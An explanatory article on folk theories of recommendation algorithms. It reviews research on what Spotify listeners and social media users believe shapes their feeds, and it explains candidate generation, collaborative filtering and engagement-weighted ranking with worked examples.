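# Folk theories of recommendation algorithms: what people think decides their Spotify and social media feeds

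## What is a folk theory, and how does a recommender choose?

Folk theories of recommendation algorithms are the informal explanations that people form, mostly from everyday use, for why Spotify, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube or X shows them one thing and not another. These theories guide how people use the apps. The software behind these choices is a recommender, which picks and orders items (songs, videos, posts) for each user. Some folk theories are close to the truth and others are badly wrong. Most people have no way to check, because the companies disclose only part of how their recommenders work. Researchers in media studies and human-computer interaction have been collecting these theories since about 2015.

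Two people can explain the same app in different ways. Ridley (2023), in *Using folk theories of recommender systems to inform human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI)*, surveyed 19 Spotify users and then interviewed them for about an hour each. One said, "The only cues that it's getting are the ones that I'm feeding it." Another suspected that Spotify, when in doubt, would "give me the thing they're being paid to promote". A listener who thinks she supplies all the cues has much more reason to choose her songs with care than one who suspects paid promotion.

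### What counts as a folk theory

In 2011, the psychologists Gelman and Legare used the term "folk theory" for the intuitive causal explanations people use to make sense of the world and intervene in it. Someone who believes that wet hair gives you a cold has a folk theory, because the belief gives her a cause for colds and something to avoid.

DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, found this definition too narrow for technology, because people can have firm expectations of what an algorithm will do to them without any idea of how. They define folk theories as "intuitive, informal theories" that people use to explain what a technological system does and what effects it has, and that shape how people respond to the system and use it. This wider definition includes opinions about consequences as well as causal models, so researchers can study people who would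 never guess how the code works. But it is loose enough that a mere complaint can qualify as a theory. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, adds that a folk theory can be useful without a full mechanism, and that one person can keep holding theories that contradict each other.

Several neighbouring terms overlap with this one. A mental model is a person's internal picture of a device, which she can run through in her head to predict what the device will do. Ridley treats "mental model" and "folk theory" as two names for the same thing, and often nothing hangs on the difference. Where there is one, it is mostly a matter of who holds the belief. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, a study of how Americans use their thermostats, chose the word "folk" because a social group shares such theories and picks them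 up from daily life or from other people. A mental model can be one person's private construction. (The line is not sharp: DeVito and colleagues write of theories that "individuals" develop.)

The algorithmic imaginary is a broader idea. For *The algorithmic imaginary*, Bucher (2016) corresponded with 25 people who had tweeted about Facebook's algorithm. The term covers how people imagine, perceive and experience algorithms, including how they think algorithms should behave, and what these imaginings lead people to do. It includes feelings. Shannon, a career counsellor in her forties, was amused to get Facebook advertisements for products aimed at younger people after she blogged about Taylor Swift, but she found her usual ones, for wrinkle cream and fat loss, "slightly offensive". Her annoyance at what Facebook assumes about her isn't a claim about how the algorithm works, so a researcher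 interested only in her mental model would leave it out. Bucher includes such moods because they change how people use the platform.

Algorithm awareness is the extent to which people know that algorithms select much of what they see. Someone can know this without any idea of how the selection works, whereas a folk theory offers some explanation, right or wrong. DeVito points out that people need some awareness of algorithms before they can theorise about them. Bucher recounts an early study by Eslami and colleagues in which some Facebook users did not know that software filtered their feeds, and instead attributed what they saw to the habits or intentions of friends and family.

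### Theories about criteria and theories about effects

DeVito and colleagues drew a further distinction by studying angry reactions to a reported change at Twitter (now X). In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would order posts by their predicted relevance to each user instead of by time. Over five days, people posted 102,827 original English-language tweets under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. The researchers sorted 10,050 of these by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. Of the hand-sorted tweets, 2,321 (23%) expressed some theory of what the algorithm was or would do.

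They call a theory operational if it includes some criterion by which the algorithm chooses. An abstract theory has no such criterion. Its holder only expects the algorithm to do something to the timeline, usually something bad.

| Theory | Kind | What the person expects | Hand-sorted tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Operational | The most popular posts or accounts come first | 270 |
| Platform-directed | Operational | People see what Twitter wants them to see | 266 |
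| Relevance | Operational | Twitter uses some measure of the user, such as clicks, to guess what she wants | 181 |
| Generic | Abstract | The algorithm will affect the timeline somehow | 778 |
| Opposition | Abstract | The algorithm will be the opposite of a chronological timeline | 713 |
| Comparison | Abstract | Twitter will work like another platform, such as Facebook | 113 |

Fewer than a third of the theories were operational. That share probably understates what people can say, because tweets were then limited to 140 characters and the users were speculating about a system none of them had yet tried. In the earlier interview and survey studies that DeVito and colleagues review, Facebook users described quite specific mechanisms.

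The distinction matters for judging whether ordinary users are right. Published code or an experiment could confirm or refute "Only popular tweets will get through", but not "Algorithms ruin everything", the tweet that gave the paper its title. The second belief can still affect behavior, since someone who holds it may leave the platform. DeVito and colleagues also found that more specific theories tended to go with more specific complaints. Among the hand-sorted tweets that accused Twitter of a cash grab and also contained a theory, for instance, 69% expressed the theory that the company would decide what people saw. Because the theory and complaint appear in the same tweet, the data don't show which came first.

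### A wrong theory that works

A folk theory can be wrong about how something works and still be useful to the person who holds it. The standard example comes from Kempton's study of home heating.

A thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer but not hotter. Kempton calls this the feedback theory, and heating engineers regard it as simplified but essentially correct. Many of the people he interviewed in Michigan instead held what he calls the valve theory, in which the dial controls how much heat comes out, the way a tap controls water. The most articulate of them was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who said that turning up the thermostat was "like stepping on the gas pedal". So when Bill came home cold, he might turn the dial up high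 to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down later.

Other people thought as Bill did. Of the 12 people in Kempton's focused interviews, two described the full valve theory and at least three more described part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat at full. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, 24% to 46% would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand. From these small samples, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

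Kempton's study is interesting because it shows how well the wrong theory serves the people who hold it. A person who believes in the valve theory turns the heat up when the weather gets colder. A working thermostat should make this unnecessary, but in many houses draughts and uneven heating leave the outlying rooms cold in winter, so turning up the dial is the right thing to do. Setting the dial too high in a cold house doesn't make the furnace work any harder, but it may well make someone comfortable sooner. Their clothes, the walls and the furniture are still cold when the air first reaches its normal temperature, and warmer air makes up for that. People who hold the valve theory also expect a lower setting to burn less fuel. They are right, though the actual reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its shell. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who held the more accurate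 feedback theory, wrongly insisted that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, since the furnace would have to warm every object in the house again in the morning.

People who hold the valve theory adjust the thermostat more than they need to, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down. Kempton's case rests largely on reasoning about how houses and bodies warm up, not on comparing the bills of people with different theories. He had automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey townhouses, and in one house somebody changed the setting about every hour while awake, as a valve theorist might. But he had not interviewed the residents, and he acknowledged that a quarrel over the right temperature could produce the same record. He concluded that it was still unclear whether valve theorists would benefit from changing their theory.

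Changing their minds would be hard in any case. While talking about his parents' furnace, which switched itself on and off through the night, Bill worked out something close to the feedback theory, but he thought it described more sophisticated systems. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before.

A householder can believe the false valve theory for life because the thermostat stays the same, but a company can change its feed overnight. DeVito gives the hypothetical case of a closeted queer woman who uses Facebook to keep in touch with both a local queer community and her intolerant family. She reasons that Facebook matches the subject of a post to people's interests, so she fills her posts with tags that would never interest her relatives. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something behind the scenes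 and the strategy fails through no error of hers.

### From a vast stock to a few hundred candidates

A feed that shows the newest post first, as early social media timelines did, needs no folk theory, because anyone can see why a given post is at the top. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* explains that such a feed gives users an accurate mental model but scales badly. As the amount of material grows and people's free time does not, the newest post becomes less likely to be the one they would most like to see. Users who want an audience also learn to post constantly to stay at the top.

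A recommender selects items by prediction rather than by when they were posted. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, describe it as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and determines which to show a user. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a good deal is known about how these systems work, but that knowledge has not spread far. Outsiders often assume the systems are too complicated to understand. The general design is much the same across platforms, though the details differ.

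A recommender uses data about items and data about users. The data about a song or video includes its genre, topic, upload date and popularity. The data about a user consists of signals, which The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) sorts into two kinds. Explicit signals are deliberate statements of preference, such as a rating or a like. Follows and taps on "Not interested" also count. Implicit signals are behaviour from which the software infers a preference, such as how long someone watched, what they clicked and what they scrolled past.

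Implicit signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) imagines a user who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The pause looks the same whether he enjoys such videos and wants more, found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it out of hatred, or wasn't watching at all because his spouse had started talking to him. Music recommenders face a similar difficulty. *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* (Zeng, 2025) notes that streaming services rarely collect ratings and so have to rely on listening histories and playlists, but that people play songs they do not especially like for all sorts of reasons.

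The platform first removes items that break its rules, a step called moderation, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025). The next step is candidate generation, a rough selection of items that might suit the user, which has to be quick because there are so many items. According to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, YouTube's candidate generator cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands, and one system may run several generators, each nominating its own set. An item that no generator nominates cannot appear in the feed, even if the user would have liked it.

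One common way to find candidates is collaborative filtering, which recommends to one person what people with similar behaviour have chosen. Suppose Mira has finished songs 1, 2 and 3, Jonas has finished songs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Priya has finished songs 1, 5 and 6. Mira's history is more like Jonas's than Priya's, so the system would suggest song 4 to her.

A simple measure of how alike two listeners are is the number of songs both have finished, divided by the number that at least one of them has finished. For Mira and Jonas that is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. For Mira and Priya it is 1 out of 5, or 0.20. The software scores each song Mira has not heard by her similarity to the person who finished it, so song 4 gets 0.75 and songs 5 and 6 get 0.20 each. It therefore nominates song 4. This method uses no information about what the songs sound like, and Mira has never met Jonas or expressed an interest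 in him or in song 4.

Real services do this with millions of listeners, and the main difficulty is missing data. Zeng writes that in a large song catalogue, most listeners will have played less than 0.1% of the songs. Tracks with many plays have an advantage because there is more evidence about them. Services can partly solve this with content-based filtering, which compares the items themselves, for example by analysing the audio, and so can handle a song that hardly anyone has played.

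Collaborative filtering is also the step where a sensible personal explanation most easily goes wrong. Brown recounts the story of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix offered her more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". People who get such recommendations naturally conclude that they behave like the users the recommendations seem meant for, and they may well be right, since past behaviour weighs most when social media recommenders judge which users are alike. But location, language and friendships can also count. Brown invents a man, Hao, who draws the same conclusion from his own feed and lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many gay residents. His feed might reflect his address, and he could not tell from the feed alone. The groups that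 the software finds also don't have to match any that people would recognise. For example, two users may count as similar because both recently bought a novelty sweater.

### Scoring and ordering the candidates

With a few hundred candidates left, the system can afford a closer look at each. For every item it estimates how likely this particular user is to respond in certain ways: to like it, comment on it, share it, watch it to the end. It then multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Thorburn and colleagues give a simplified formula of this kind, which Brown reproduces:

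Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for probability, a number between 0 and 1. The formula is an illustration, not any company's real one. With these weights, a one-in-ten chance that the user shares a post adds as much to its score as the certainty that she likes it. The negative terms lower the score of items that look like spam or bait, whatever response they might get. A company's judgement enters through the weights, which people choose partly for commercial reasons. Companies tune their feeds for longer sessions, more engagement and more return visits because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

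A smaller example shows how the arithmetic can surprise a viewer. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that an app scores videos on two predictions only, with a weight of 1 for a like and 2 for watching to the end. Video A has 2 million likes. Video B has 900. For one particular user, the system predicts the following:

| | Total likes | Chance that she likes it | Chance that she finishes it | Score |
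|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 2,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.22 |
| Video B | 900 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.60 = 1.30 |

Video B ranks first by a wide margin. Video A's 2 million likes are not part of the sum, because the score depends on what this user is likely to do. The likes could still have helped Video A indirectly, by getting it nominated as a candidate or by raising the predicted chance of a like. For a user with other habits, the order might be reversed.

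Penalties can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the app also subtracts 10 times the probability that a video is clickbait, and a classifier puts that probability at 0.20 for Video B and zero for Video A. Video B's score drops to 1.30 − 2.00 = −0.70, and Video A ranks first with 0.22.

Sorting by score alone can make a poor feed. If one creator's videos all score well, the user gets that creator over and over. Most systems therefore have a last stage, re-ranking, which can move items up or down depending on what else is in the list. The usual aim is variety, which Brown notes tends to increase engagement over the longer term. Companies can also use this stage to apply other rules and for exploration, which means deliberately showing items whose appeal to the user is still uncertain.

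Without the clickbait penalty, if Videos C and D, from the same creator as Video B, scored 1.10 and 1.00, the order by score alone would be B, C, D, A. A rule against showing two videos in a row from one creator would change the feed to B, A, C, and D would have to wait until a video by another creator could go between C and D. The user would then see Video A in second place, with its 2 million likes displayed, and could easily conclude that the likes put it there.

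## What do Spotify listeners think decides their recommendations?

Spotify users see their recommendations but not how they were chosen. Discover Weekly, a playlist that Spotify's software makes for each listener every week, appears only as a list of songs, so listeners have to guess whether a song is there because of their own listening, other people's listening or a payment. Since 2018, researchers have collected such guesses in Costa Rica, Canada, the United States, Mexico and several European countries.

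The Costa Rican study is the most thorough. For *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (2020), Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues interviewed 30 people, 15 men and 15 women aged 19 to 52, for about 40 minutes each. Every interviewee opened a Spotify account on a projected screen, went through its contents, and explained how Spotify worked and why it had recommended the music there.

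A year later the researchers held four focus groups with 22 other people. They asked everyone to draw how Spotify worked and how it came up with its recommendations, and each group then discussed the drawings. The researchers used these "rich pictures", which come from a late-1970s method for helping people in conflict reach agreement, to bring out assumptions that people take so much for granted that they would never put them into words. After three rounds of coding, they concentrated on the two theories that were most typical of the material and most coherent. The interviews also contained other ideas about Spotify, so these are not all the theories that Costa Ricans hold.

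### The buddy and the machine

In one of the two theories, Spotify is something like a person. Listeners called it "a little dummy" or "my little buddy", and drew it with eyes, hands, legs, hair or a smiling face. They believed it learned their tastes by watching everything they did in the app. Even people who objected to humanizing Spotify could find it hard to avoid. When one focus group described it as "very intense" and "a stalker", Gloriana, a 20-year-old student, said she would rather not humanize it, but she suggested calling it "an online hacker", which also describes a person.

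Most of these listeners accepted being watched in exchange for good suggestions. Pablo, a 23-year-old electrical engineer who had drawn a smiling stick figure, had heard that electronic gadgets listen to people. "That's a bit scary," he said, "but that's how things are." Others trusted Spotify less. Maria thought it wanted to be friends because there was money in it: "He laughs with me, but he is not feeling anything behind that smile." Leo, an audiovisual producer, called it "a demon" that takes control of everything, but also said he couldn't get through a week without his Discover Weekly and those of three other people.

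People who think of Spotify this way believe that it watches them to find socially similar users, then recommends what is typical of that group. Leo imagined that the platform wants "to average between factors". Carla, a 52-year-old audit specialist, took the recommendations to be the average taste of many listeners, so she followed them to find out what young people were playing and "not feel so outdated".

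The other theory is that Spotify is a machine. Listeners drew boxes, circles or the company's logo, and called it "a very long code" or "a feedback control system". They compared it to a mine or an encyclopedia, which gives good results to anyone who supplies the right input. They saw supplying that input as the user's job and usually called it "training". Juliana, a 45-year-old doctoral student, deletes songs she dislikes from what streaming services offer her, and after some years of this she gets fewer surprises. Mario, a musician, drew the catalogue as a series of boxes, from broad categories such as genres to increasingly narrow ones. He and others thought that Spotify starts with songs it could offer to anybody and, with enough feedback, ends with music that suits only one person. Viviana, an engineering student, called this "purification".

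Both groups thought recommendations depend on listening habits, such as how often and on what occasions someone plays music. They also mentioned the listener's mood and features of the music, such as genre, style and tempo. They disagreed about how Spotify combines these things.

For example, a 50-year-old accountant might play fast salsa every Friday evening while she cleans the house. If Spotify averages the tastes of similar listeners, it will use her age and circumstances to recommend whatever people like her tend to play on a Friday evening, which may not be salsa. Skipping those songs won't change the average. If Spotify is a machine that she trains, it will recommend more fast salsa the next Friday, and she can train it to leave out songs with too much brass by skipping them.

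Both ideas are partly right about collaborative filtering. Leo and Carla are right that other people's listening matters, but this method finds those people mainly by what they play and does not need to know that a listener is 52 or works in an office. The listeners who train Spotify leave out the strangers whose listening supplies the songs, as Jonas's listening supplied song 4 for Mira, though they are right that their own plays and skips matter.

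Siles and colleagues argue that people adopt whichever of the two theories is useful to them socially. Some used their theory to present themselves. Rubén, a student of electrical engineering, pointed out that "feedback control system" was a term from his field, and Viviana answered a fellow participant who described Spotify as a social being by asking, "Are you an Arts major or something similar?" But occupation is a poor guide to what people believe, since Pablo with his smiling stick figure was an engineer and Mario with his boxes was a musician. For others, the theory was connected to their friendships. If they see Spotify as a go-between among friends, its recommendations give them something to talk about.

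People also base their ideas about Spotify on other apps. Juliana assumed that Spotify's algorithm kept pushing her towards the same things because she thought Netflix's did. Mario instead understood Spotify by contrast with Apple Music, which he found more private.

The researchers also give a cultural explanation. They write that Costa Ricans highly value harmony within a group, so a recommender that keeps pushing songs on them offends them the way a pushy acquaintance would. The country abolished its army in 1948, and Latin American states have no long history of effective mass surveillance, which might be why listeners found Spotify's surveillance only a little scary. The machine theory appeals to listeners because it matches what streaming companies tell customers everywhere, so by adopting it they can feel part of a worldwide conversation about music and technology. These explanations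 are plausible, but the researchers interviewed nobody outside Costa Rica, and they call for comparisons between countries.

### What 19 North American listeners rated

Ridley's study of 19 Spotify users in Canada and the United States offers a rough comparison. It began as a doctoral thesis, *Folk Theories, Recommender Systems, and Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence (HCXAI)* (2022). Ridley recruited the participants through Twitter, then surveyed and interviewed them. Most called themselves "passionate" or "keen" about music and listened every day or most days, and 81% were satisfied with their recommendations.

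Survey participants first answered open questions about how Spotify used information to make recommendations for them and what they could do to shape those recommendations. They then rated how much each of 22 factors mattered, from "very important" to "not important". The factors fall into five rough groups.

| Group | Factors on the list |
|---|---|
| The listener's own actions | Likes; what she plays, how long and how many times; playlists she has made |
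| The music | Similarity to songs she has liked or played |
| Other people | What friends play; what other people in general play; what people of her age, location or education play; other users' playlists |
| Her situation | Where she is; what she is doing; what she is feeling; time of day; day of the week; season |
| Publicity | Songs or artists that Spotify promotes; her own posts about Spotify; comments about music on social media; reviews |

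Listeners rated their own actions highest. In *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories* (2024), Ridley reports that 18 of the 19 participants (95%) rated "What I listen to" as very important, 17 (89%) gave that rating to the number of times they listen, and 13 (68%) gave it to likes. Participants also often mentioned skipping songs and adding them to their library, which were not on the list and so presumably came up in the open questions. They gave consistently lower ratings to what other users do and to anything the software would have to infer. Neither of Ridley's articles gives separate figures for age, location, friends or promotion, so the published results do not show how many listeners thought each of these counted.

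The low rating of other users' behaviour fits the Costa Rican machine theory, which also leaves out that half of collaborative filtering. These listeners rated likes highly but well below plain listening, so they did not think that the heart button was the main way to tell Spotify what they wanted. Engineers would call listening an implicit signal and a like an explicit one, though Ridley counts playing a song among the "explicit actions" because the listener does it deliberately.

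Participants also answered a question about whether algorithms or people made the recommendations. Eleven of the 19 (57.9%) said "solely by algorithms". Seven said "primarily by algorithms and partly by humans", which Ridley considers correct. One did not know, and nobody thought humans made most of the recommendations. Ridley rightly concludes that most participants held an incorrect belief, but the mistake is small. Spotify's human editors put together playlists, and the company mixes their choices with automatic ones. A listener thinking only of their personalised playlists might reasonably leave out the editors.

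### Seven theories, often in the same head

In interviews held days or weeks after the survey, Ridley found seven folk theories and named each after what the listener thinks Spotify does.

The first theory is that Spotify *complies*, meaning that it follows the cues users give it. One listener said it got no cues except the ones it was fed. Another said it works only because listeners "are teaching it to work".

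The opposite belief is that Spotify *decides*. In this view, the software pursues its own aims and the listener has little say. One person was happy to put Spotify "on cruise control". Another complained that it "silos me into a particular style", and a third saw only a "giant black box" that they could do nothing about. This belief also includes the suspicion that Spotify falls back on songs it is "being paid to promote".

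Listeners who think that Spotify *dialogues* believe that they share control with the software. One said, "I'm feeding it, it feeds me." Mario in Costa Rica had used nearly the same words: "Users feed the platform and the platform gives them content in return." A different researcher found the machine theory again in a different country and language, which is some evidence that it is more than a local idea or a product of one team's coding. Some of Ridley's listeners found the exchange too limited. One said, "Give me a bigger vocabulary and then make it meaningful."

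Listeners who hold the *surveils* theory believe that Spotify collects a great deal of data about them. One said, "I don't like that they know so much about me," and also disliked being the subject of wrong assumptions. Another called giving up personal information "part of the deal" and "a world that I've accepted". This is very close to Pablo's "that's how things are", but it came from North America, where one would expect more alarm from Siles and colleagues' account. Costa Rica's peaceful history may explain something about attitudes there, but it can't be the only reason people resign themselves to being watched. A simpler reason is that they like the recommendations they get in return.

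The *exploits* theory, as Ridley describes it, is that the system uses one person's data to improve another person's recommendations. One listener objected that "my choices, my preferences, are being harvested" for a product that others pay for. The listener dislikes the practice, but the complaint is a fair description of collaborative filtering. Listeners seem to notice more readily that their own plays improve strangers' recommendations than that strangers' plays improve theirs.

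People who hold the *withholds and conceals* theory think that Spotify deliberately hides how its system works, and that this is why nothing they do seems to have much effect. One wanted to find out "what they have me pinned as". Spotify added a general explanation of its recommendations in 2021, but Ridley notes that it sits in a rather obscure menu.

Finally, some believe that Spotify *empathizes*, sensing how they feel and choosing music to match. Six of the 19 (32%) had rated "What I'm feeling while I'm listening" as important or very important, but the interviews suggest that they were unsure of this belief. Asked whether Spotify inferred feelings, one person answered, "Yeah, I think so", and another doubted it but "wouldn't be surprised if I'm wrong". Spotify says that it does not infer emotions. Mood was also a standard part of both theories in Costa Rica, but people there could have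 meant something weaker, such as that Spotify offers sad playlists to someone who has been playing sad songs.

The same numbered participants appear under several of these seven headings, so the headings don't describe seven kinds of listener. The person who supplied "the only cues" also called Spotify "a complete black box", spoke of a "bargain" over personal data, and found that training the algorithm took a lot of effort. These views are compatible, since someone can be sure what information Spotify uses, know nothing about how it uses it, and still be tired of providing it. It is harder to believe both that Spotify only follows listeners' instructions and that it pushes songs for its own profit, though a person might believe the first when the music is good and the second when it is bad.

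A listener's theory matters most when a recommendation is bad. Ridley's listeners were annoyed when Spotify had "all that information" about them and still missed what they thought was obvious. A listener who sees recommendations as a dialogue with Spotify can conclude that she has trained it badly, or that it has stopped responding to her. A listener who believes that Spotify conceals its workings will take the same bad song as a sign that the company is trying to "push or deter" certain artists, and neither listener can tell from the song itself which explanation is right.

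### Money, bias and narrow niches

More recent studies have found more suspicion. In *Surfacing Problematic Recommender System Behaviors Affecting Music Discoverability*, Porcaro, Mirabella and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Italian listeners who had grown up with digital technology to look for new music and say what they thought of the recommendations as they went. Listeners repeatedly raised concerns that recommenders reinforce society's biases, that commercial interests determine which music gets exposure, and that the software confines people to narrow niches.

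Listeners can agree about what Spotify's software does and disagree about whether they want it. Viviana and Mario in Costa Rica, whose account fits the machine theory, described a system that keeps narrowing its choices until they suit one person, and they considered this an improvement. The Italian listeners were describing much the same process when they worried about niches. Ridley's participant who felt pushed into a single style had also complained about it, as had Juliana, who was proud of having trained her streaming services but said Spotify always recommended her the same things. Someone who opens Spotify to hear familiar music while working may be glad of the narrowing, but the Italian participants had just been asked to find something new.

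*Perceptions of Fairness in Music Streaming*, Holm and Sørensen's study for the EU-funded project Fair MusE, draws on listening histories and interviews from 36 users across Europe. Many felt that recommenders steered them. "The algorithm is trying to force me to listen to something," said one. They often suspected that money was behind this, and some compared it to payola, the old practice in which record companies secretly paid radio stations to play their songs. One respondent reasoned that the same artists keep appearing because "they put more money into it, so they get promoted more", while smaller artists go unheard. Another, who was also a musician, thought that streaming had "brought back Payola". Several wanted services to label paid promotion.

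That respondent saw the same names again and again and inferred that payment was the cause. The observation could be accurate and the inference still wrong. Collaborative filtering favours songs with many plays, so famous artists would turn up often even if nobody had paid. A listener who sees only the finished playlist cannot tell whether payment or popularity put them there.

Some of the shift towards suspicion could also come from the questions researchers asked. Holm and Sørensen asked about fairness, and Porcaro and colleagues were looking for problematic behaviour by recommenders, so people were likely to voice complaints. Ridley, and Siles and colleagues, asked mainly how Spotify works, and got more answers about feeding and training. The earlier interviews also included distrust of Spotify's motives, such as Maria's insincere friend and the North American listener who suspected paid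 songs, but it was less prominent.

The effect of the questions is clearest in a second Italian study, which reached almost the opposite conclusion about how much thought listeners give to the subject. Porcaro and Monaldi (2025), in *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*, interviewed 21 Italians aged 20 to 48 in autumn 2023. The interviewer asked each person one long opening question about Italian music, online platforms and how well algorithms represent musical reality, then only kept the conversation going, for example by repeating the person's last words. The interviews lasted 17 minutes on average. The researchers then analysed which emotionally loaded words occurred together.

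One study found that people used streaming platforms out of routine, felt detached from the algorithms and had little critical understanding of how they work. Listeners noticed differences of language and national culture in the music but showed limited awareness of how recommendations might represent men and women differently. In the think-aloud study, by contrast, listeners "actively develop folk theories", and bias in society was one of their three main worries. The studies had different participants and took place in different years, but their methods probably explain much of the gap. Listeners can react to a list of recommendations in front of them, but when asked an abstract question about "representativeness" they have to recall examples, and they might have many opinions they don't think to mention.

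Even in the second study, one participant gave a good account of how recommendation works. They said they usually played three or four bands and got suggestions of similar music or of songs liked by people with the same listening habits, which covers both content-based and collaborative filtering. They found some suggestions interesting and others less so, and thought this was normal.

Trust varies within these groups too. Galati's (2025) master's thesis, *Beyond the Algorithm*, based on interviews with 14 listeners in Italy and Sweden, found tension between trust and scepticism, and between wanting surprises and wanting control. Avila Torres and Beer (2025) interviewed listeners in Mexico and also argue that trust is important for understanding how people respond to recommendations. A folk theory can therefore include beliefs about the company's motives as well as about how its software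 works. Two people may agree on how Spotify uses their plays, but if one thinks the company is trying to please her and the other thinks it is trying to sell her something, they will hear the next recommendation differently.

### What a few dozen volunteers can show

Each of these studies had between 14 and 52 participants, all volunteers, and none was a poll. These limits affect some conclusions more than others.

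Small samples are good for finding out which theories exist, as long as the theories are fairly common. If one listener in ten holds a belief, 30 interviews with randomly chosen listeners have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one believer. If only one in a hundred holds it, the chance falls to about 26%. So the Costa Rican interviews probably caught most beliefs that are common among people like the interviewees, but they could easily have missed rarer ones. Long interviews also bring out the reasoning behind a belief, which a tick-box questionnaire would miss. For example, Carla follows recommendations because she thinks they are averages.

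Ridley's sample of 19 participants is too small to give precise percentages. If they had been drawn at random from all Spotify users, the finding that 11 of them credited algorithms alone would be consistent, by the usual 95% standard, with a true share of anything from about 34% to 80%, so it would not show whether this is the majority view. The true share rating "What I listen to" as very important would be at least about 74%, while the share who gave any real importance to their feelings would be between roughly 13% and 57%. This difference is large enough that the order of the two factors is safer to trust than the exact figures.

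But Ridley did not draw people at random, and no calculation of this sort can correct for who volunteers. People who answer a call on Twitter for a study about Spotify are likely to care about Spotify. The Costa Rican researchers recruited through social media profiles linked to a university and deliberately chose self-described heavy users, because such people had thought about the recommendations and had more to say. Most were well educated. *Make-Do-With Listening* (Raffa, 2024) went further and studied musically competent listeners, whose views, Raffa argues, researchers often overlook. Samples like these probably make the belief that listeners can train Spotify look more common than it is, since people who listen for hours a day have a reason to train it and the chance to notice when it seems to learn.

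Interviews also have a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. Ridley acknowledges that people may say one thing and do another, or give a reason because the interviewer seems to want one. A listener who had never wondered about Discover Weekly may make up a theory when asked. Ridley tried to reduce this risk by returning to the survey answers in the interviews, and some participants changed their minds about how Spotify used their information or what they could do to influence it. Returning to the answers may have made them more considered, but the changes also suggest that some theories were still forming during the study.

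These studies provide the least evidence about casual listeners, who put on whatever Spotify offers while cooking and don't think about it again. Siles and colleagues recommend studying casual users and people without formal education next. Porcaro and Monaldi came closest to reaching casual listeners, because they recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, and required only that participants be adult Italian citizens. They found detachment and routine, whereas the other studies found listeners who thought of Spotify in terms of buddies, machines and bargains.

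## What do social media users think decides their feeds?

Spotify listeners know that Discover Weekly is a recommendation. In the early 2010s, Facebook didn't label its News Feed, the list of updates on the home page, as one, and many people thought it showed everything their friends posted. So the first theories researchers collected about social media feeds were mostly about friends. Theories about what a person watches came later, with YouTube and TikTok.

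### Facebook users see what they had missed

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), invited 40 Facebook users from in and around Champaign, Illinois, to a laboratory for one to three hours each. They used quotas to roughly match the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and income. All but one used Facebook every day.

The researchers asked 40 Facebook users to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public story with all her friends, then asked whether it would appear in their own News Feed. They didn't ask directly whether an algorithm filtered the feed because that would have revealed the filtering. Twenty-five participants (62.5%) thought the story would appear. "I bet it would be on my News Feed," said one. If these people missed a story, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The other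 15 knew that Facebook left some stories out.

The researchers then opened FeedVis, a program they had written to compare a person's feed with everything her friends had posted over the past week or less. One column listed every story, and the next listed only those Facebook had put in the feed. Another view sorted friends by the share of their stories that appeared in the feed, from "rarely shown" (at most a tenth) to "mostly shown" (at least nine tenths).

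Fifteen of the 25 who had not known about the filter were very surprised by the length of the full column. One compared it to waking up in *The Matrix*. Eleven also found out that they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven of them had assumed that a friend who never appeared didn't post. Another participant knew that a friend had family troubles and thought she had closed her account. The paper takes its title from a participant who had drawn a sadder conclusion from a friend's silence: "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person." Without knowing it, these participants held a folk theory that the feed showed everything their friends posted, and they had been judging their friendships by it.

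When participants could rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the stories. Eslami and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that the algorithm missed strong feelings about which friends should appear. One participant, for example, was dismayed to find a brother under "sometimes shown". People moved a smaller share of the stories because many of the hidden ones were birthday greetings or friends' comments to one another, which few wanted back. By the end, 21 of the 40 participants had come to appreciate the filter.

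The 15 people who already knew about Facebook's algorithm had mostly worked it out alone. Twelve noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others. One, with about 900 friends, felt that only 30 of them ever appeared. Seven reasoned that there was too much material on Facebook for anyone to see all of it. Three had learned of the algorithm from other people or the news.

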